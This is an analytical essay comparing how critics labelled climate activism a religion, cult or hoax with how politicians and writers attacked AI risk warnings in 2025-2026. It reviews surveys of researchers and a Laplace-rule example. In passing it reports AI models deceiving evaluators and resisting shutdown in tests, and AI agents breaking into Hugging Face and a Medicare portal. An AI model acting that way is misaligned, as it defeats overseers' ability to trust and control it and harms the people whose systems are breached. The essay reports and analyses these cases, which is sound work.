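The studies' results may conflict because their designs differed. Van der Linden and colleagues prepared people for one claim and, in their most effective version, refuted in advance the petition that participants then saw. Spampatti and colleagues tested general reminders against twenty different messages, which is closer to what people meet online. They also measured participants' own beliefs, feelings and behavior, which are harder to change than an estimate of what scientists think.

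The warnings may also account for only part of the earlier success. *Counteracting climate denial*, a 2024 review, reports the criticism that some inoculation studies underplay the role of consensus messaging. In the 2017 petition experiment, everyone who got a warning had already read the 97 percent message, and the general warning repeated that scientists agreed.

It is also unclear how long the protection lasts, which matters because a politician who calls climate science a religion may repeat the phrase for years. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which inoculation still gave full protection when the misleading message came a week later. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, published in November 2026, describes the effects as relatively stable but is more cautious about simple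 warnings and labels.

### Answering the cult label itself

Some scientists worry that joining protests makes them look like members of a movement. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, a 2026 paper, reviews the evidence. Surveys taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science found that liberals' attitudes toward scientists improved while conservatives' attitudes worsened. In a later experiment, participants read about scientists who either endorsed protests against oil and gas drilling or joined them. Joining the protests did not make the scientists less credible than endorsing them, but neither did much to increase support for climate policy. The experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of activism, so it cannot show whether doing so would have protected scientists' credibility.

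Researchers could adapt the cigarette advertisement experiment to the cult label. They could teach participants about the genetic fallacy, using Boudry's example of tobacco companies that brought up the Nazi smoking ban, then give them an article that called climate activists a cult. A useful warning would help readers notice when the article offered no evidence about the climate. Researchers would also need to check that the warning didn't make readers dismiss fair criticism and so protect a false claim. They could do this with a second article, such as one reporting that scientists had rejected Roger Hallam's prediction of 6 billion deaths.

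## The charge moves from climate to AI

In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, warned that people might use doubt about advanced AI for political ends, as others had used doubt about climate change. The investor Peter Thiel linked climate activism with AI risk advocacy in a 2025 lecture, and President Trump linked them in several posts in September 2026, using the hoax label. Other writers used the religion charge or the cult label. Thiel's version fits none of the three.

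### What Baum expected

Baum wrote two papers in 2018 about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the first, he distinguished skeptics who want to understand a question from skeptics who want a political result, such as avoiding regulation, though one person can want both. His main precedent for the second kind was the tobacco industry, which insisted for decades that the science on smoking was unsettled. He took no side on whether superintelligence was dangerous.

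Baum saw only hints of political skepticism at the time. Doubters weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked anyone personally. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once used a quotation that compared Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but later apologized. The psychologist Steven Pinker's dismissal of the danger reminded some observers of climate contrarians. Baum thought Pinker's comments were poorly informed but knew of no evidence about his motives. Eight years later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) still distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

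Baum thought doubt raised for political ends might work even better against AI warnings than it had against climate warnings. Many of the people who know most about AI also build it, so they could lose money or freedom if governments restricted it. He compared this to relying on the geologists who map fossil fuel deposits to provide climate science. AI researchers also had reason to distrust grand claims, because the field had lost funding when earlier hype collapsed. And the science was harder to settle. Researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory how greenhouse gases trap heat, but forecasts of superintelligence depend on disputed ideas about intelligence.

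Baum expected companies to spread doubt if regulation threatened their profits, though he thought they might instead voice concern to look responsible. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks overblown, which fit Baum's first scenario better. Baum was right that doubt about AI would become political, but the heads of several leading AI companies sided with those warning of the risks.

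In his second paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum preferred preventing the spread of false claims to correcting them later, because they linger in memory even after people accept a correction. He proposed teaching prominent AI researchers about superintelligence, as others had taught television weather forecasters about climate change. He also wanted misinformation to hurt the reputations of people who spread it, and he suggested legal requirements like those in a case against the tobacco company Philip Morris.

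Penalizing skeptics makes more sense when experts agree. Baum wrote that experts had reached no consensus on superintelligence and were less likely to reach one than climate scientists had been. Without a consensus, advocates who punish a skeptic may be punishing someone who is right. They would also give critics a real example of the persecuted heretic that climate contrarians often invoke.

### Thiel on Thunberg and Yudkowsky

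On September 15, 2025, exactly 22 years after Crichton's speech at the Commonwealth Club, Peter Thiel gave the first of four private lectures there on the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian tradition. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He said the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science. It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) took these words from recordings that the Washington Post had reviewed. Thiel meant Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gizmodo pointed out that he had once funded Yudkowsky's work.

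Thiel was describing a type of person. Reason (2025), which also obtained recordings, reported that he never explicitly said who the Antichrist was. He called climate activists and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an account of Thiel's later essays on the subject, describes the legionnaires as people who sincerely want to prevent a disaster and, in trying to do so, unwittingly help build institutions that a tyrant could take over.

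Thiel thinks the activists are sincere, so he is not accusing them of a hoax. His charge also differs slightly from the religion charge, because Crichton criticized environmentalists for having a faith, whereas Thiel gives activists a part in a story from his own faith. The closest climate precedent is the Cornwall Alliance's *Resisting the Green Dragon*, which also warned of a spiritual danger in environmentalism.

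Thiel fears that people frightened of extinction will accept a world government, and that it will become totalitarian. This political argument does not depend on the idea of the Antichrist. Someone with no religious beliefs could share his fear and ask who would enforce a global treaty on AI and what would stop the enforcers from abusing their power. An advocate of the treaty could answer that inspectors with narrow powers are less dangerous than uncontrolled superintelligence. The two could then argue about how to design the treaty.

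Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theology prevents this kind of argument. If regulators are serving the Antichrist, asking whether a particular carbon price is well designed becomes spiritually dangerous. Lichtenberg also finds it convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate Palantir and the AI companies close to him, but accepts that the theology may be sincere. The first objection is better, since Thiel's investments have no bearing on whether a world government would be dangerous.

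### A full religion charge

*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published in The Dossier before the events of September 2026, made the most complete version of the religion charge. It described a pattern in which activists prophesy a catastrophe, demand sweeping government action, and set a new deadline when the old one passes. It said activists had done this with the climate and were now doing it with AI.

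The writer did name people who had warned about both climate change and AI. Bill McKibben wrote an early book on global warming in 1989 and signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned about both dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the "Doomsday Clock", lists AI alongside nuclear war and climate change. These examples are better evidence of overlap than Trump later gave. But people who worry about one global danger may well study others, and the overlap does not show that they ignore evidence about any of them.

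The writer turned to jobs to show that AI warnings were failing. Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff had warned in a report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The writer replied that the Yale Budget Lab had found a labor market marked by "stability, not major disruption", and that Anthropic had found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. These findings are good reasons to doubt that mass job losses had already begun, but they cannot refute a forecast about the next ten years, and they have no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine might kill people.

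The writer then called the warnings unfalsifiable, arguing that activists would treat layoffs as proof of the danger and the absence of layoffs as a delay. This may be true of some activists. But a forecast of 100 million lost jobs in ten years is easy to check after the ten years are over, and the writer had just tried to check it before then.

### The week of September 8, 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on September 8, 2026, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Duncan (2026) notes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that Coxon had spent the previous three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, stresses instead that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. His pretraining experience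 is a reason to take him seriously on how developers build these models, but there was a limit to what he could have learned about Anthropic itself in four months.

On September 11, the editorial board of Issues & Insights, a conservative opinion site, responded with "The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman". The board opened with three quotations, from Coxon, Thunberg and Paul Ehrlich. It quoted Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." The Thunberg quotation was the sentence she had copied from a news site in 2018.

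A few lines later, the board quoted a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Unlike the opening line, this is a claim about what developers believe, which a journalist could test by asking them. A reader who saw only the opening line would also miss the word "could", and might conclude in 2030 that Coxon had made a prediction and been wrong.

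The board also quoted President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. The editorial left out Carter's condition that consumption continue to grow by 5 percent a year, which did not happen.

The headline uses the cult label, but the board's evidence is a list of failed predictions, which could at most help show that the people who made them reason badly. A biologist, a president, a Swedish teenager and a former Anthropic employee have no common leader, and the board identified no one who manipulated them. Whether other people's mistakes make Coxon's warning less likely to be true is a separate question.

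The same day, the climate-contrarian site Watts Up With That? published *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026), a title that calls to mind Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*. Worrall mocked articles announcing that everyone will die "by 2030, 2027, or insert your year number", which resembles Crichton's joke about the man who repaints the date on his placard. But most of the argument that followed was about technology and did not depend on a comparison with the climate.

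Worrall argued that nobody needs AI to devastate the world with a virus, because in 2001 Australian scientists published a way to make a pox virus far deadlier. Worrall also argued that an AI trying to copy itself would soon fail, because machining even simple parts is hard and a broken 3-millimeter cutting tool would be enough to stop it. Worrall's first argument doesn't account for people who could read the research but would need help to carry it out. The second is a fair objection to stories about robot factories, but software can copy itself to another computer without making any parts.

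Watts Up With That? returned to the subject in late October with a guest post, *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026). The post criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors fund work on AI risk. The writer called it "crazy" to pay for a campaign for global governance of AI. Knowing who funds a claim can help a reader decide whom to trust, as Goldman suggested, but it cannot establish whether the danger is real.

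### Trump's "same people"

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited a cyberattack in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that slowing down would be worth it.

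Trump replied in a series of posts on Monday, September 14. In one quoted by ABC News, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, said it pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump wrote that afternoon that "the same people" who had recently said climate change would destroy the world were now saying that AI would destroy it and that data centers were bad for a neighborhood. Eastman (2026) quoted the post approvingly in *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection.

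Trump returned to the theme on September 21. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes him as writing that the same people had once said, "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming." He also claimed that activists had switched to the name "climate change" because the planet was cooling. NASA explains on its website that the planet was not cooling.

The "same people" claim is true of some people. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in January 2019 that the world would end in twelve years "if we don't address climate change", though she later said she had not meant it literally. According to The Dossier, she and Sanders also introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centers until the government could set up safeguards. But Trump was answering Amodei, Altman and other technology executives, and he quoted no prediction from any of them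 that warming would end the world.

His twelve-year line also leaves out Ocasio-Cortez's condition, much as critics had misread the deadline in Thunberg's post. Even taken literally, her prediction could not yet have failed, since the twelve years run until 2031.

A previous false warning would not make the next one a hoax, and Trump gave no evidence that the people warning about AI knew they were wrong. He argued from motive instead, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin their companies, the executives' support for them is some evidence that they mean what they say.

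Trump also said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant dangers other than a machine takeover. Still, someone who thinks the government has to restrain an AI company accepts that its products can be dangerous, and the July cyberattack had already caused harm.

### Sacks and the idea of a plot

Trump's allies had already begun calling the warnings manufactured. Basu reported that David Sacks, the president's influential AI adviser and a co-host of the podcast *All-In*, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts applied the hoax label, suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks did not compare AI with the climate in the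 remarks Basu quoted, but "Doomer Industrial Complex" has a climate precedent. In 2009 Bjørn Lomborg wrote in the Wall Street Journal of a "climate-industrial complex" of businesses that stood to profit from emission rules.

David Strom, a writer for the conservative site Hot Air, explicitly linked AI doom to climate change in a September 16 article titled "The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package". In a second article that day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) argued that AI companies wanted regulation to create a cartel. He wrote that being "too big to fail" would save OpenAI and Anthropic from financial collapse, and that in return Democrats would decide what AI presents as reality.

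Strom and Trump drew the same conclusion, though Trump said that regulation could bankrupt the companies and Strom said it would rescue them. Strom's account is a more plausible basis for suspicion, because established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But a company can profit from a rule and still believe in the danger it addresses. To support the hoax label, Strom would need evidence like the tobacco industry's 1969 memo about doubt.

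He did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he thought readers should worry more about totalitarian control of information than about killer machines. People who fear extinction disagree with him about which danger matters most, but they could also want some protection against totalitarian control.

Crichton had treated environmentalists mainly as believers, but in September 2026 Trump, Sacks and Strom treated people who warned about AI mainly as schemers. One possible reason is that many of the warnings came from executives and researchers at the companies building AI, who are easier to suspect of ulterior motives than to dismiss as gullible amateurs.

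Some critics on the left also call belief in superintelligence a cult or a "secular religion". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies the label to the billionaires building AI. Émile Torres, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, applies it to both the builders and the people who fear extinction. Torres's argument has no close parallel in the climate dispute, where critics did not usually accuse oil companies and climate activists of sharing one faith.

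### The replies

Journalists who cover climate mostly responded to the climate half of Trump's comparison. Gearino's *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (2026), in Inside Climate News, presented the posts, which came around the time of New York's annual Climate Week, as a meeting of two kinds of denial. In *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, Walker (2026) disputed Trump's remark that "nobody was dead" because of warming. Walker wrote that millions of people had died from its effects and noted that the world had just had its hottest month on record.

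Raw Story went further and reported that climate change was killing millions of people every year "through extreme heat" and other environmental factors. The 2025 *Lancet Countdown*, an annual review of climate and health, put all heat-related deaths at about 546,000 a year, and some of those people would have died without any warming. Its estimates run into the millions when they include deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels. That pollution would be deadly even if carbon dioxide did not trap heat. Trump's claim is false on any of these figures, but critics can point to the error in a reply that conflates them.

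Showing that climate change is real removes Trump's reason for grouping it with AI risk as a hoax, but it does not show that AI could destroy humanity. For that, a reader has to look at the evidence about AI. Walker offered some, citing reports that the US military had nearly started a war with China after relying on false information from an AI system. Those reports are evidence that people can use AI recklessly, but not that an AI system might pursue its own goals.

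Some AI risk advocates were using the climate comparison for the opposite purpose well before Trump's posts. McKibben said he supported the 2023 statement because of the world's "failure to heed the early warnings about climate change" 35 years earlier, and that it would be smart to think AI through. Writers at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew the same lesson. The climate example shows that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades, but it is not evidence that the warning about AI is sound.

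### Policy after September

Trump's administration took up the subject despite his language. On October 4, three weeks after he alleged a hoax, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he accepted some limits in principle, telling reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

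On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. That position was closer to that of a climate skeptic who accepts some warming but opposes emission limits than to that of someone who thinks warming is invented. He had expressed concern about China in his posts from the start, and that concern explains his opposition to regulation at least as well as the hoax label does.

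The November midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates in both parties campaigned on AI, especially on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. The news site Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It reported that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the elections, but Trump would still have to sign it.

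Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject that CNBC counted in 10 states. Trump had dismissed opposition to data centers in the same sentence as fear of extinction, and he evidently did not persuade most voters in those places. But opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of Coxon's warning.

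### Polls by party

Before September 2026, Republicans and Democrats were much closer on AI than on climate change. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2022, Pew had found a gap of 55 percentage points between the parties over whether climate change was a major threat to the country.

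The parties also broadly agreed on rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. They differed more on whether to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in it to do so. None of these questions was about extinction, and people may be concerned about AI for other reasons, such as jobs or privacy.

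These surveys provide a baseline for judging the effect of Trump's posts. If the hoax label persuaded his supporters, Republican concern should have fallen more than Democratic concern on the same questions after September 14. A wider partisan gap alone would not show this, because the gap over climate change grew mainly as Democrats became more worried. Pollsters would also have to separate the effect of the posts from the effects of Coxon's resignation, the July cyberattack and the election campaign, all of which reached voters within a few months.

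## Which lessons carry over to AI risk advocacy

Climate scientists and activists have spent more than twenty years answering the charge that environmentalism is a religion, so AI risk advocates have many examples to copy or avoid. But some of their replies depended on advantages that AI risk advocates lack, such as a long temperature record and near-unanimous agreement among experts.

### Measured warming and machines nobody has built

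Climate change is already happening, and scientists can check old forecasts against later temperatures. AI risk advocates warn mostly about systems that do not exist yet, relying on arguments about how a superintelligent machine would behave and on experiments with current models. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), an AI Policy Institute voter survey that sets out both sides' arguments, notes that supporters of regulation point to controlled tests in which models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown.

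*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses a case from outside the laboratory, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Such incidents show that developers do not fully control the systems they already have. An advocate who warns of human extinction also has to argue that control will remain this poor as systems become far more capable, and that those systems could overpower everyone. Climate scientists need fewer extra assumptions, because the physics that explains past warming also applies to future warming.

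In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren compares the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves with a climate tipping point, a temperature beyond which further warming triggers irreversible changes. Both ideas explain why waiting for certainty could be harmful. But scientists can study past abrupt climate changes, and there has been no "intelligence explosion" to study. Dahlgren also thinks people understand the effects of advanced AI less well than those of climate change.

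### What AI researchers think

AI researchers have nothing like climate scientists' 97 percent consensus on warming. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents, answering one version of the survey's main question, gave a median chance of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the survey, report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

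In the 2024 round, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites these figures and thinks current ones would probably be higher. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

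Researchers at University College London (UCL) found much less alarm when they surveyed 4,260 AI experts in mid-2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9 percent thought the reverse. The researchers also asked what worried the experts most about AI, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) concludes from the answers that extinction was not their main concern.

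The two sets of results are compatible. Someone may think that AI will probably cure diseases and also that it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. That person may still expect more benefits than risks, or may worry most about misinformation because it is already spreading. Even among the pessimists in the 2023 survey, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

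The wording of the extinction question is also in dispute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how AI Impacts framed it. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. But the survey's own results ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the wording.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about the risk of AI directly killing more than 10 percent of the world's population. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Researchers widely agree that the danger deserves more study but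 disagree about its size.

They have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of these famous math problems, about the equations of fluid flow. Climate scientists have a long record of forecasting temperature, which is what they warn about, whereas AI researchers have a record of forecasting what AI can do but not the catastrophe they warn about.

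### Companies, parties and time

ExxonMobil and other oil companies funded groups that disputed climate science, but AI companies are on both sides of the argument about AI risk. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI warn about their own products, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

Alexander lists the usual theories that companies invent a danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. He answers that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. This is strong evidence against calling Amodei's concern a hoax, though Anthropic could still profit from regulation.

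Alexander also claims that experts outside the companies are as concerned as those inside. He shows that many outsiders are concerned, since most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics, but he gives no comparable figure for company employees.

American opinion on AI had not split by party the way opinion on climate change had, at least before September 2026, so AI risk advocates have an opportunity that climate scientists had largely lost by 2008.

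They may have little time to use it. Scientists have had almost four decades to test James Hansen's 1988 forecast. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That month, researchers at AI companies asked for government help in finding ways to pace AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They feared that AI systems would begin to design their successors while still having goals their developers had not intended. A Treasury official quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gave the Trump administration's reply, which was that "We can't pause" because China would not.

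The dates that AI risk advocates predict don't leave decades to build a consensus, and critics will quote those dates for years if they turn out to be wrong.

### The argument from failed doomsdays

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) draws on a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Thelot describes a common pattern in which people in a flawed world hear a prophecy, suffer, come close to destruction, find a savior and enter paradise. AI warnings fit this pattern, with superintelligence as the Antichrist and the researcher who controls it as the savior. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

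One of Thelot's own examples weakens this conclusion. A story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last moment fits the pattern too, but that wouldn't make a real asteroid any less dangerous. The pattern also combines beliefs held by different people. Some AI enthusiasts expect paradise, while some people who fear extinction expect no savior.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller uses a better comparison, to warnings from well-informed people about modern weapons. After World War I, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unavoidably toward a strategic nuclear war. Neither prediction came true, but World War II killed tens of millions of people, and fear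 of nuclear war may have helped to prevent one. Mueller's examples are a good reason to distrust claims that disaster is certain, but a weaker reason to ignore a danger.

An invented example shows how much the choice of past alarms can matter. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a chance from past cases, gives

starting chance = (real alarms + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2).

Suppose we count 200 predictions of the end of the world, all false. We might then start by giving the next one a 1 in 202 chance of being true, or about 0.5 percent. Suppose we also count 20 warnings from scientists who had identified a physical cause. Three were followed by the harm they predicted, fourteen were false, and three concerned real dangers that governments dealt with in time. The warning about the ozone layer belongs in the last group, but someone who counts only the disasters that happened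 would record it as a false prediction.

Next comes evidence about the new case. Suppose that experiments in which AI models deceive their evaluators are five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. We then multiply the odds by five:

| Alarms counted | Real alarms | Starting chance | Chance after the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-the-world predictions | 0 of 200 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
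| Scientific warnings, counting heeded ones as false | 3 of 20 | 18% | 53% |
| Scientific warnings, counting heeded ones as real | 6 of 20 | 32% | 70% |

The same evidence leads to 2.4 percent or 70 percent, depending on the comparison. A critic can also dispute the factor of five. If the evaluators set up situations in which almost any model would deceive them, the factor falls to about one and the results barely change the starting chances.

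The last two rows estimate the chance that a danger is real, not that it will kill everyone, because the scientific warnings in the example were not about extinction. No list of past alarms could include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it. Even the lowest estimate does not support Thelot's conclusion about policy, because governments prepare for many disasters that have less than a 2.4 percent chance.

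### A comparison with Christian prophecy

In a 2022 essay for an effective altruism contest, a student of philosophy and religion applied the argument to both causes. The student reasoned that because every past prediction of the end of the world had been wrong, a new one had to be clearly different to deserve belief. Climate scientists could meet this test by pointing to 17 older climate models, all of which had correctly projected warming and ten of which had come close to the observed rate.

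In the student's view, AI researchers could not. A 1973 British government report described widespread disappointment with the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in failure in 1992 after spending $850 million. The student cited the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who traced popular books about AI to Jewish and Christian visions of the end. Some technologists now expect to upload their minds and live in perfect virtual bodies, much as believers once expected God to resurrect them in glorified ones. Both evangelicals and AI researchers predict a sudden break in history, whereas climate change is gradual and follows known causes.

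The student concluded that effective altruists should prioritize climate change over controlling superintelligence, but still thought AI was dangerous because companies were already handing decisions to programs that maximize profit. That danger did not depend on any story about the end of the world.

A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that the climate movement had strong apocalyptic tendencies too. This reader thought the student was comparing unlike things, because many of climate scientists' intermediate predictions had come true, but so had many predictions about AI progress, and the final catastrophe had not happened in either case. Another reader pointed out that recent forecasts of AI progress had often been too cautious, citing the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The student granted that this made AI warnings somewhat more credible.

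Someone else asked whether the person who first proposed the greenhouse effect, in 1824, was closer to a prophet than a scientist, since nobody had yet measured any warming. A good theory can justify a prediction before the predicted event happens. But physicists could test the parts of the greenhouse theory separately, which is much harder to do with a theory about what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

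The reply most relevant to how much advocates can borrow from climate science is that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction. The student was comparing their fairly moderate claims with the most extreme claims about AI. Comparing Roger Hallam with AI engineers who expect cyberattacks would have made climate warnings look worse.

The student's parallels with Christianity add little to the case against AI warnings. AI's record of broken promises was a better argument, at least in 2022. AI has since improved faster than many experts expected, so its past failures are now a poor guide to what it can do, and they were never much evidence of whether it would be dangerous.

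### Critics who accept the danger

Some prominent critics of AI doom want AI to be safer. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips, but he accepted that AI has real dangers. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter in Rand's voice, observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it.

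Pinker argues that advocates treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, which faster thinking cannot replace. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could not work out how to defeat humanity by thinking alone. It would have to experiment, and people might notice.

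In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will eventually surpass people. He adds that the AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, which suggests that something general is improving.

He also turns the argument from failed forecasts against Pinker. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and it then improved very quickly. These forecasts are a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's doubts about what AI will be able to do, but they do not answer his point about experiments, because a very capable system could still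 need them.

In November, Pinker attacked "AI 2027", an AI Futures Project forecast that Alexander coauthored and that gives specific dates. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone. Pinker remarked that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. A reader could easily take 2027 for the date of extinction, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Although the forecast could still be badly wrong, humanity's survival through 2027 would not prove that.

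Other critics object to putting numbers on the risk. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Harford (2026) likewise complained in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make the number up, and Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

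They are right that nobody can calculate this probability the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. But someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide how seriously to take the danger, and a number at least lets others see how far they disagree. Dates can also easily change when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk's article restates Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030", several years earlier than he wrote.

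Korman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus think talk of doom does harm. Korman thinks the Medicare breach shows that the real danger is mundane, and that developers' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill all humans by 2030 but accepts many other risks. Both would have reason to support stronger security and testing. Advocates would lose potential allies if they treated them like people who call the whole subject a hoax.

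### Answering the facts and making forecasts

The climate experiments suggest that detailed answers to specific claims work better than general warnings. To give such answers, AI risk advocates need facts that outsiders can check. For current systems, they can point to the July cyberattack or publish the details of a test in which a model deceived its evaluators. For future systems, they mostly have arguments. They can answer an objection, as Alexander answered Pinker's, but they can't settle it by measurement, the way temperature readings can settle a dispute about warming.

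Marcus thinks Jacob Coxon could testify to what his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but considers some of Coxon's other claims speculation. The lesson carries over to AI if advocates also separate what they can testify to from what they are speculating about.

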